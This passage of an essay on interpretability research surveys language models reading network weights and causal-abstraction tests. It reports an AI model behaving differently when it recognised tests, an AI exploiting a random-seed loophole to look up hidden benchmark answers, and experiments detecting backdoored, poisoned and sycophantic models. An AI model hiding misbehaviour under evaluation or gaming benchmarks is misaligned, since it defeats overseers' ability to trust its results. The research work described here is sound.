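It is disputed whether such pieces could ever add up to a full account of a large model. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called working out what models are thinking overridingly important and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied the next month, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), that we should assume the mechanistic approach will fail.

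They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Summaries also leave out unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to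 detect and alter some of a model's traits.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks. Olah never promised that an explanation would fit in a paragraph, and engineers work with operating systems that no one person could hold in mind. A large model can also have a short description, as the reduction from 16 million lines to three illustrates. But somebody could have written those three lines without training a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. The objection about unusual cases therefore matters most, and a rule that accepts a 90% match does not answer it.

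In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning and models acting as agents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach" but does not call it useless. The team now wants researchers to measure their progress on concrete tasks, such as predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour, and to try the simplest methods first.

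Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised the tests. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team says that significant impact doesn't require near-complete understanding.

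The new policy is close to what Yona described years earlier, since expert reverse engineers also examine only the part that matters. They can safely ignore the rest because a programmer's functions usually have clear boundaries. In a network, however, when a researcher disables the part she has studied, an unexamined part may take over its role.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher speaking for himself, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares limited methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which often leaves the programmer confused. With a real debugger, she can immediately see that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. A safety method may stop working as systems change, and he argues that people are more likely to foresee the failure if they understand why the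 method works.

Gao also points to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model chooses the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models with very few connections instead of explaining existing ones. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of explanation that researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could see it as a reason for doubt.

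One reader replied to the essay that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires accounting for the whole model, since any other part might invalidate the answer. If a well-supported answer is enough, it is unclear how the ambitious programme still differs from the pragmatic one. I think the reader is right about certainty, but the two programmes still differ in what researchers choose to work on. Someone who wants a complete explanation has a reason to study the parts of a model that no current safety problem involves.

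Potts defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, listing improvements that came from looking inside models, including an image classifier that was the best in 2013 and better designs for some language models. These cases are evidence against the claim that interpretability has produced nothing, but all of them came from partial understanding, so they support Google DeepMind's position at least as well as Gao's. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, unsurprisingly rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argues that each camp is right about something important and misses something. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate, with different goals.

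The ambitious goal is hard to reach even for small networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone seeking complete explanations. The largest has 1,408 parameters, but ARC did not think the field was close to fully understanding the collection.

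## Giving the weights to a language model to read

In autumn 2026, researchers began to print all of a small network's weights as text, give them to a general-purpose language model and ask what the network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues started this on 2 November with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They call the practice weight-space programming, a term that also covers writing and editing weights, but only reading them offers an explanation of an existing network. *WeightBench* (2026) contrasts weight-space programming with weight-space learning, an older field that develops specialised methods for analysing and generating weights. Like other kinds of code-reading, reading weights this way might reveal behaviour that nobody has triggered yet.

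### Naming a game from its weights

Takehi and colleagues trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a ten-by-ten grid. Astra named all four games without tools or a list of candidates. For Breakout, it read the network's 17,253 weights and stated 99% confidence in its answer.

The prompt helped, because it labelled the input channels with roles such as "agent" and "obstacles". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed how much this gives away. The networks have 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 inputs and 32 units in the first hidden layer, so 16,000 of the weights connect a known kind of object in a known cell to a hidden unit. For each input, one can compute the length of its list of 32 weights,

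√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and plot the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, the "agent" map picks out the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks that anyone who saw these maps could name at least three of the games.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within each matrix, so they were using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt. However, an input cell that is never active during training keeps its small initial weights, so the first layer is almost a record of where each kind of object appeared, and the two models could have identified the games from that record alone.

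To find out, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. Astra got the layout right every time. For a network that had learned Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game. For an earlier version that used only six of the holes, it found those six. However, it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. In a game where an asteroid dodges bullets from a ship, Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs.

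Astra did better once, on a game where the player stays in the middle row and fires up or down. It inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because they had strong weights even though the player never left its row, but it did so in only one of three runs.

Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a much smaller model could do one of the original game tasks. Goworek and colleagues ran that model 33 times per game, and it was right a little under 40% of the time. This was better than its score on shuffled weights (17 of 116), but a single correct answer from it is still weak evidence.

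### Familiar shapes

Labelled grids are unusually easy to read, so in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory. These inputs have no spatial layout, and the networks all had the same number of inputs and outputs. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time on Pong and Freeway but never on Ms. Pac-Man.

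For Pong and Breakout, the language model first found the bytes with unusually large weights, and Kundu's own calculations confirmed that it had picked the right ones. It then used published memory maps it had memorized to identify what those bytes store, such as the position of the ball. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the bytes that stood out, but it had not memorized a map that fitted them.

In Kundu's next test, Claude could evidently reason from a network's weights, but it usually relied on the network's size. Kundu took four networks trained on different control tasks and padded them all to 8 inputs and 4 outputs so that their size would not reveal the task. A well-known moon-landing benchmark also has this size, and Claude named that benchmark in 26 of 28 attempts. When the networks were padded to 10 inputs and 5 outputs instead, Claude named another benchmark of matching size in 21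 of 28. All seven responses in this second version that mentioned padding or unused inputs were correct. In one, Claude argued that the weights on an unused input would never change during training, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and identified the task from that.

### An audit of image classifiers

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, examined this problem with larger networks and less help from the prompt. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five collections of pictures:

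- CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal
- KMNIST, handwritten Japanese characters
- photographs of cats and dogs
- photographs of fast food
- SAT-6, satellite images of six types of land.

Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight, rounded to three decimal places, and a description of the layers, but not the names of the collections or their classes. It had no calculator and could not run code or the network.

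Claude's local arithmetic was good. In the sessions Ahmed tallied, only 2 of 164 quoted items failed to match the weights. Claude also worked out that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. The networks keep a running average of the variance, which starts at 1 and by default retains 90% of its old value at each update. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and many of the stored variances were close to 0.729.

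For the Japanese characters, Claude even worked out that the pictures were grey, although the prompt said they were in colour. The same grey values had been copied into the red, green and blue channels. Identical channels receive identical updates, so any difference between their weights must date from before training. Each first-layer filter has 27 inputs, and the software draws its initial weights between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so two of them can differ by at most 2/√27, or about 0.385. No difference between channels in the network was larger. This suggests that the pictures were grey but doesn't prove it, because two networks trained on colour pictures of food also stayed within the limit.

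Claude then named the wrong dataset. It said with 80% to 85% confidence that the characters came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It also said that all three fast-food networks had learned CIFAR-10. In a satellite network that was 99.57% accurate, Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, which stands for trees, but it had decided that the pictures showed animals, so it called output 4 "frog". It also noticed that outputs 1 and 3, which stand for building and road, were closely related, but it called them cat and dog.

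Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle, and the sampling sometimes misled it. In a cats-and-dogs network, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the picture, where heads and ears would be, but across all 78 units the evidence was strongest in the second of four rows. Ahmed did not ask Claude to calculate a network's output for a specific picture, which would have tested more directly whether it could follow the whole computation.

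### Moving the labels and scrambling the weights

Claude named CIFAR-10 correctly, with 90% confidence, and in a later session it named all ten classes in the right order. It could have worked out the classes from the weights, or recognised the dataset and remembered its standard order. Ahmed distinguished between these possibilities by renumbering the outputs.

The last layer turns the hidden units' activations h into one score per class, z = Wh + b. Reordering the rows of W and the entries of b in the same way moves each class to a new output but changes nothing else in the network. In the standard order, the vehicles are at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7 and, with the labels renumbered to match, the network was as accurate as before.

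Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. It can't have been reciting the grouping from memory, because it would then have answered 0, 1, 8 and 9. But it also said that the groups matched the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it called output 2 a bird when it was the aeroplane. If it had identified the classes by following visual features through the network, it would have found the aeroplane at its new position. The test is therefore strong evidence against that explanation of its earlier success, although Ahmed ran it only once.

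Claude had largely acknowledged this in a session on the unaltered network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

A second control scrambled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays. This kept each array's shape and the numbers in it but destroyed the computation. Claude's confidence fell from 90% to 45%, and it correctly reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing. Its earlier confidence had therefore depended on more than the network's shape and the range of its weights. It still guessed CIFAR-10, partly because that dataset is so common, and did not identify the weights as scrambled.

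Scrambling is a less informative control than renumbering the outputs. It removes both the evidence needed to understand the network and the patterns needed merely to recognise the collection, so a reader relying on either should do worse. Renumbering leaves the computation intact, but a reader who understands the network will then give a different answer from one who merely recognises the collection.

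### What the weights leave open

Suppose the people who prepared the satellite images had called class 4 "frogs" instead of "trees". Training uses only the number 4, so every weight would have come out the same, and even the most skilled reader could not recover the name from the weights.

As with the rewired switches earlier, the weights determine a function but not what its inputs and outputs stand for. A reader who knows that the inputs are the pixels of a photograph can work out which pictures would score high on output 4 and compare them with things she has seen. But the satellite network only had to distinguish six types of land, and dark green may be enough to separate trees from the other five, so she might find only a preference for dark green, which fits frogs as well as trees. Claude mistakenly treated a guess about the data as if the weights supported it.

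In one of Kundu's experiments with language models, Claude could run code on the middle layers of small models that predict text one character at a time. Kundu had removed the parts that connect the models' vectors to characters. In all 15 runs, Claude found the attention head that best copies earlier text, but said that the training language was English, even when it was Python code or Japanese in Roman letters. Claude had a clue from the weights, since it estimated that the Python model distinguished 75 to 100 characters and the other two only 26 to 38, but it explained the difference away. In the original study, Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts, but Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that it was choosing among three candidates and was only 48% to 62% confident in its answers.

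### When the weights settle the answer

A reader should do much better on questions that are only about the function. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) built WEBench, a benchmark that allows this comparison. They sorted its 1,461 scored cases by what determines the right answer: the weights alone, the weights together with statistical assumptions stated in the task, or the network's behaviour on real data that the solver doesn't receive.

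The solver was GPT-6 Astra, which worked under very different conditions from Claude in Ahmed's audit. It could write and run programs to analyse the weights, and run a network up to 50 times. The table shows the cases it passed in the three types of task that involve analysing a network. The last row covers the whole benchmark, including tasks that involve creating or changing a network.

| Task | Weights alone | Weights and stated assumptions | Unseen real data |
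|---|---|---|---|
| Read a property of the network | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 65 of 126 |
| Diagnose a fault | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | none set |
| Verify a claim | 15 of 15 | none set | 32 of 57 |
| Whole benchmark | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 |

One of the hard questions in the first column involved a recurrent network with six counters. Astra had to work out exactly how many steps each output would take to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, while a single run of the network covered only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and solved the resulting equations with the Chinese remainder theorem. As a much smaller example, suppose an output is active when both a counter of period 3 shows 2 and a counter of period 5 shows 3. If both counters start at zero, the output is first active at step 8, and then every 15 steps. Astra passed all 20 cases without running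 the network.

Of Astra's 243 failures across the benchmark, 241 involved weights that a network had learned from data, and 228 of those also depended on unseen real data. The dependence on unseen data seems to matter more. On learned weights, Astra failed 6% of the cases that did not depend on unseen data and 31% of those that did. One of the hardest tasks was much like Ahmed's control. Astra had to match the shuffled outputs of a classifier to 12 breeds of dog or cat, and when it received three names or none, it passed 2 cases out of 12. It compared the outputs' weights to judge which breeds looked alike, so it could fail a case by swapping two similar breeds.

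A model can also get the right answer without understanding the network. In an early version of the naming task, Astra sometimes recovered the random seed behind a network's initial weights, and in one case it used the regenerated weights to look up the hidden answers. After Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani closed this loophole, passes on the naming task fell from four out of five to none.

A language model can sometimes work out what a network computes without seeing the data it depends on, because the model may know a lot about what photographs look like. On 15 cases that depended on unseen photographs, chosen from those where Astra had done worst, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14 and Astra passed 1. In the same comparison, both solved all nine cases whose weights came from a program rather than from training. Networks of that kind can be very readable. Goworek and colleagues gave two models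 a Breakout network that Astra had written and asked them to translate it into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested.

### Access to the weights or the ability to calculate?

Astra could use programs on WEBench, so its success there might have come more from computation than from reading the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, had already criticized the original study for mixing experiments in which Astra read raw weights with others in which it wrote Python.

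In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage to predict who would die within a month. In some of the simulated data, they planted a relationship that no medical knowledge could reveal. For example, they added 0.9 · max(l₃ − 6, 0) to the log-odds of death, so the risk rose once a made-up laboratory value l₃ passed 6. Astra had to write a simpler formula for what each network computed, and the formula had to reproduce at least half of the planted effect.

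With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six runs, and repeated runs on the same network could give very different results. When it failed, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the network's slope at one typical patient and applied that slope to everyone, mistakenly treating a local surrogate as a global one.

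With a tool for running calculations, Astra could handle networks with as many as 38,401 weights, and it found what Liu and Yang had planted in every one of 39 runs. These included 12 runs in which the tool let it get the network's predictions but not see the weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted in them.

For these networks, seeing the weights added nothing once Astra could experiment. That may not hold for every network. These ones respond smoothly to at most 20 inputs, and the prompt included the meaning of each input and of the output. A network that misbehaves only on one rare input could pass many experiments. Without tools, a reader that struggles with 3,457 weights could hardly follow the 125,000 in Ahmed's audit.

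One check suggests that Astra reads the function a network computes when the network is small enough. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks and reversed the signs of half of them, adjusting the other weights to keep the predictions the same. Astra still found the same relationships at almost the same strengths.

The wording of the instructions also affected whether Astra answered. When Liu and Yang asked which groups of patients had a predicted risk out of line with their other characteristics, or asked for a repair, Astra declined in 17 of 21 runs. It wrote, for example, that one can't call a risk too low without something to compare it with. That is correct, and it is another question that can't be answered from the weights alone. With an extra paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable standard and state it, Astra answered in all 24 runs.

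A model trained specially to read weights runs into the same limit on calculation. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict the outputs of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters each, from their weights. It first had to calculate a whole MLP block in one pass:

h_out = h + W₂ · GELU(W₁ · h)

GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. Accuracy stopped improving at 45%. The model had learned to use only h and ignore the weights, which is enough to be right 45.1% of the time because the block adds its result to h.

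Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into steps. The language model did one weight-matrix multiplication at a time, five for each prediction, and ordinary code did the rest. Its accuracy on unseen transformers rose to 99.0%. The model could already use the weights, but it could not chain several operations together in a single pass.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

An auditor would mostly want to know whether a model does something undesirable that tests have missed. Takehi and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect undesirable behavior in pairs of small language models. One model in each pair was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights. When it could write prompts and see which words each model attended to, it identified the right one in all three pairs.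 Maier notes that random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

Claude did better in Kundu's version, where it used the weights to choose correctly in all six attempts, two on each of three pairs. Kundu had supplied the model's vocabulary and the vectors for its tokens, so Claude could calculate which attention heads copy answer labels such as "A" and "B" to the output. It reasoned that a sycophantic model would do more of this copying. The vocabulary let Claude connect numbers to words, which it couldn't do when it guessed "English" every time. The task also suited this method unusually well, because these sycophantic models had learned to do little more than copy a label.

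Kabra and colleagues looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They trained their weight reader only on harmless oddities, such as units that never become active, and then tested it on tiny transformers with backdoors. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. It also flagged 20% of the clean models at a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors. Kabra and colleagues say the weight reader detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism.

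Goworek and colleagues found the same limitation in models with 190 million parameters. They poisoned one model's training data so that a keyword would trigger gibberish, then asked Astra to find the poisoned model by reading weight files without running code. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs, based on the poisoned model's learned vectors for some very rare tokens. It identified those tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the model was poisoned through a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could easily be luck.

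They also trained small add-ons that changed another language model's behaviour. Given a pair of add-ons, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases when it made the model always lie or run a scam, but did no better than chance when the bad behaviour appeared only after a keyword. Astra didn't find the trigger or describe what the altered model would do in any of these tests. An auditor using Astra might learn which model to investigate, but would still have to discover the behaviour by other means.

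## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states

Someone who reads a network's weights, alone or with a language model's help, may propose that the network runs a particular algorithm. Showing that the network and the algorithm produce the same outputs can't confirm this. A stronger test is to replace one of the network's internal states with the state from a different input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the network and the algorithm still agree.

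### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this test, treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention overrides some of those rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. The network's variables are its activations. The algorithm has far fewer variables, and people can understand them.

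An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and specifies which states of that part stand for which values. The researcher chooses the parts, then runs the algorithm and the network on the same inputs to see which states go with which values. This step can rule out an alignment before any states are swapped. In the XOR network, for example, a variable for x1 can't be aligned with h1, because h1 is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

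The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether we intervene first and then translate, or translate first and then intervene:

τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

Here L_i is the network's full state after an intervention i, τ translates that state into values of the algorithm's variables, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm's state after ω(i). The equation must hold for every intervention the alignment covers.

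In practice, researchers use interchange interventions:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model.
2. Align its variables with parts of the network.
3. Pick two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the network on s and save the state of the part aligned with a variable V. Then run it on b with the saved state in place of its own.
4. Run the algorithm on b, but give V the value it has on s.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other inputs and variables.

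Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps on which the outputs agree. If T is the set of tested combinations of base, source and variable,

IIA = (1/|T|) Σ 1[N(b; V ← s) = A(b; V ← s)]

where N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and 1[…] is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap, and IIA is just the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

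Researchers can test every swap in a small enough network. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. The algorithm was an exact abstraction of the network. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the swaps. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA then supports the alignment on the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

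### The swap test on the XOR network

"Exactly one of the two" means "at least one, but not both", so we might guess that the XOR network computes OR and AND, then returns "OR and not AND". The quantity h1 − h2 is 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for the other three inputs, so we can align it with OR. We can align h2 with AND, since it is 1 only for (1, 1).

To swap OR, we take h1 − h2 from the source and keep h2 from the base. To swap AND, we take h2 from the source and keep h1 − h2 from the base. In either case, h1 becomes the sum of the two quantities, and the output is still h1 − 2·h2. Some of the swaps are:

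| Base | Source | Variable swapped | h1, h2 after the swap | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | OR | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | AND | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | AND | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | OR | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | AND | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |

Four bases, four sources and two variables allow 32 swaps. The network's output matches the algorithm's exactly on 30 of them, an IIA of 93.75%. The two failures are in the last two rows, where the swap makes OR false and AND true. The algorithm then returns 0, but the network subtracts 1 from 0 and returns −1.

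Whether these are real failures depends on what the algorithm is supposed to explain. If we count any output above 0.5 as "yes" and any other as "no", −1 means "no" and all 32 swaps match. Geiger and colleagues do something similar with their shapes network, where the result is "true" if one output is larger than the other. This is reasonable if the claim is only about the network's decisions, but "OR and not AND" is not a fully accurate account of the number it computes.

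A lenient measure also makes it harder to tell alignments apart. Suppose we align OR with h1 alone, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. Only 20 of the 32 swaps then match exactly, but all 32 match after thresholding. The table compares the two alignments with a swap of h3, which never affects the output. The last column covers only the swaps on which the algorithm's output should change.

| Swapped parts | Exact matches | Matches after thresholding | Exact matches where the output should change |
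|---|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 for OR, h2 for AND | 30 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 10 |
| h1 for OR, h2 for AND | 20 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 4 of 10 |
| h3 for either | 22 of 32 | 22 of 32 | 0 of 10 |

Swapping h3 scores 69% because most of the swaps shouldn't change the output. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore means little until we know what a swap that has no effect would score on the same inputs.

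### Learning an alignment

We could find h1 − h2 by looking at the weights, but nobody can do this for a layer with thousands of activations, so early users of the method had to guess which alignments to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who guesses wrong may miss a real causal structure.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns the alignment instead. It looks for a few directions in activation space that together carry a variable, even if no single neuron does. If the columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length one, and h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swapped activation is

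h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

This replaces the part of h_b that lies along the k directions and leaves the rest alone. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent until the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps that played no part in the training. (The alignment of OR with h1 − h2 needs a slightly more general method, because swapping OR and swapping AND move the state in directions that aren't perpendicular.)

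DAS is trained on outputs, so it can find directions that produce the right output for the wrong reason. Alignments that are flexible enough can fit any algorithm. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used several controls against this in *Interpretability at Scale*. They tested Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on whether a price lay between two bounds, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms that would all solve the task. The two that compared the price with one or both bounds reached an IIA of 0.90 and 0.86. An algorithm that used the midpoint between the bounds reached 0.70, and one that stored the whole interval as a single variable reached 0.72.

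Random directions already gave about 0.60 for the last two algorithms, so a score of 0.70 is only a small improvement. For the algorithm with both bounds, random directions gave 0.53 at one position, while the learned directions gave 0.83. Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on a model with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA reached as much as 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero when they changed the prompts. The alignments in Alpaca held up under such changes. For example, an alignment learned with one pair of bounds worked just as well with another.

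Even a perfectly aligned variable may not be a basic part of the computation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but the aligned representation consisted of smaller representations of the two words' identities. A representation of whether two objects are equal did not break down in this way.

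The search can also find almost nothing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in four-digit arithmetic at two stages of a model's training. Swapping the carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, this happened 1.6% of the time at one stage and 12.5% at the other. The model may not use a carry, or it may store one in a form that DAS can't find. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove the structure is missing, because a variable might be represented in a highly non-linear way.

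### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to choose between two algorithms that Llama 3.1 8B might use to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that the model's representations of the months form a circle, so it might find the answer by moving six steps around the circle. It might instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

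Feucht and colleagues first looked for the point where the model combines its inputs. They trained DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer in the activations at the prompt's last token. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer began to work. The same change occurred at that layer for days of the week, hours and ordinary addition.

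This result fits both algorithms, so the next experiment swapped states between addition problems and questions about months. If the model computes an ordinary sum, the state from "6 + 8 =" should turn the answer to any question about months into "February". It did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, the state from "six months after August" made the model complete an addition problem with 14. Sometimes it wrote 114 instead, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. Counting answers like 114, the predicted sum appeared in over 60% of examples.

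The clearest evidence against the circle comes from questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so a model that simply moved around a circle would not distinguish them. After the swap, however, Llama wrote different numbers for the two sums.

The experiment also helped to explain the model's mistakes. The model got some questions about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of these cases, swapping its internal state from the month question into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (30 for the October question). The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

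Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. They did not explain the step in their algorithm where the later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes another test, which treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations can be swapped without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, if an activation carries only the value of OR, we should be able to replace it with the activation from any other input that has the same value of OR. If a part of the network has no role in the hypothesis, we should be able to replace its state with one from any input.

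Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output. For each part of the network, it randomly picks an input that is equivalent under the hypothesis and uses that input's activation. Researchers then measure how much of the model's performance remains. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another network classifies strings of parentheses.

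On the XOR network, suppose the input is (0, 1), where OR is 1 and AND is 0. We might draw h1 − h2 from (1, 1), h2 from (0, 0) and h3 from any input. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as without the replacements. Every such replacement preserves the output for all four inputs. If we hypothesize instead that h1 alone carries OR, we might draw h1 = 2 from (1, 1), which changes the output from 1 to 2.

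Causal scrubbing detects the inaccurate alignment but misses the two mismatches from the swap test, because it never makes OR false and AND true at the same time. Geiger and colleagues explain that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore doesn't test whether changing a variable in the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

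Scrubbing is also easy to pass with a hypothesis that allows few replacements. The hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows none, so the network's performance can't drop. A good result is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed large changes.

### States the network would never produce

Both mismatches in the XOR network involved the hidden state h1 = 1, h2 = 1. Each of these swapped values occurs on some input, but no input produces both, since h2 stays at zero until h1 exceeds 1. The network's response to this state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

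Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly produce activations that differ from natural ones. Suppose a class of inputs produces activations that fill a disc of radius r, with one activation at the right-hand edge and another at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand activation with the second coordinate of the top one gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three kinds of intervention on trained models, including DAS, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones.

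These unnatural states are often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that sends the unnatural part to zero, the layer's output doesn't change. But an intervention can also appear to succeed by a route that no natural input takes. Grant and colleagues built a small network with a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. To turn a state of class B into one of class A, they used the common technique of adding the average difference between the two classes. For one input, the network did switch to class A, but only because the intervention activated that unit.

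An intervention may also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state led to class A when a separate context signal was below 0.75, and to class C when the signal was between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, the context signal produces class C only when it exceeds 1. A researcher who tested only context signals below 0.75 would not notice the problem.

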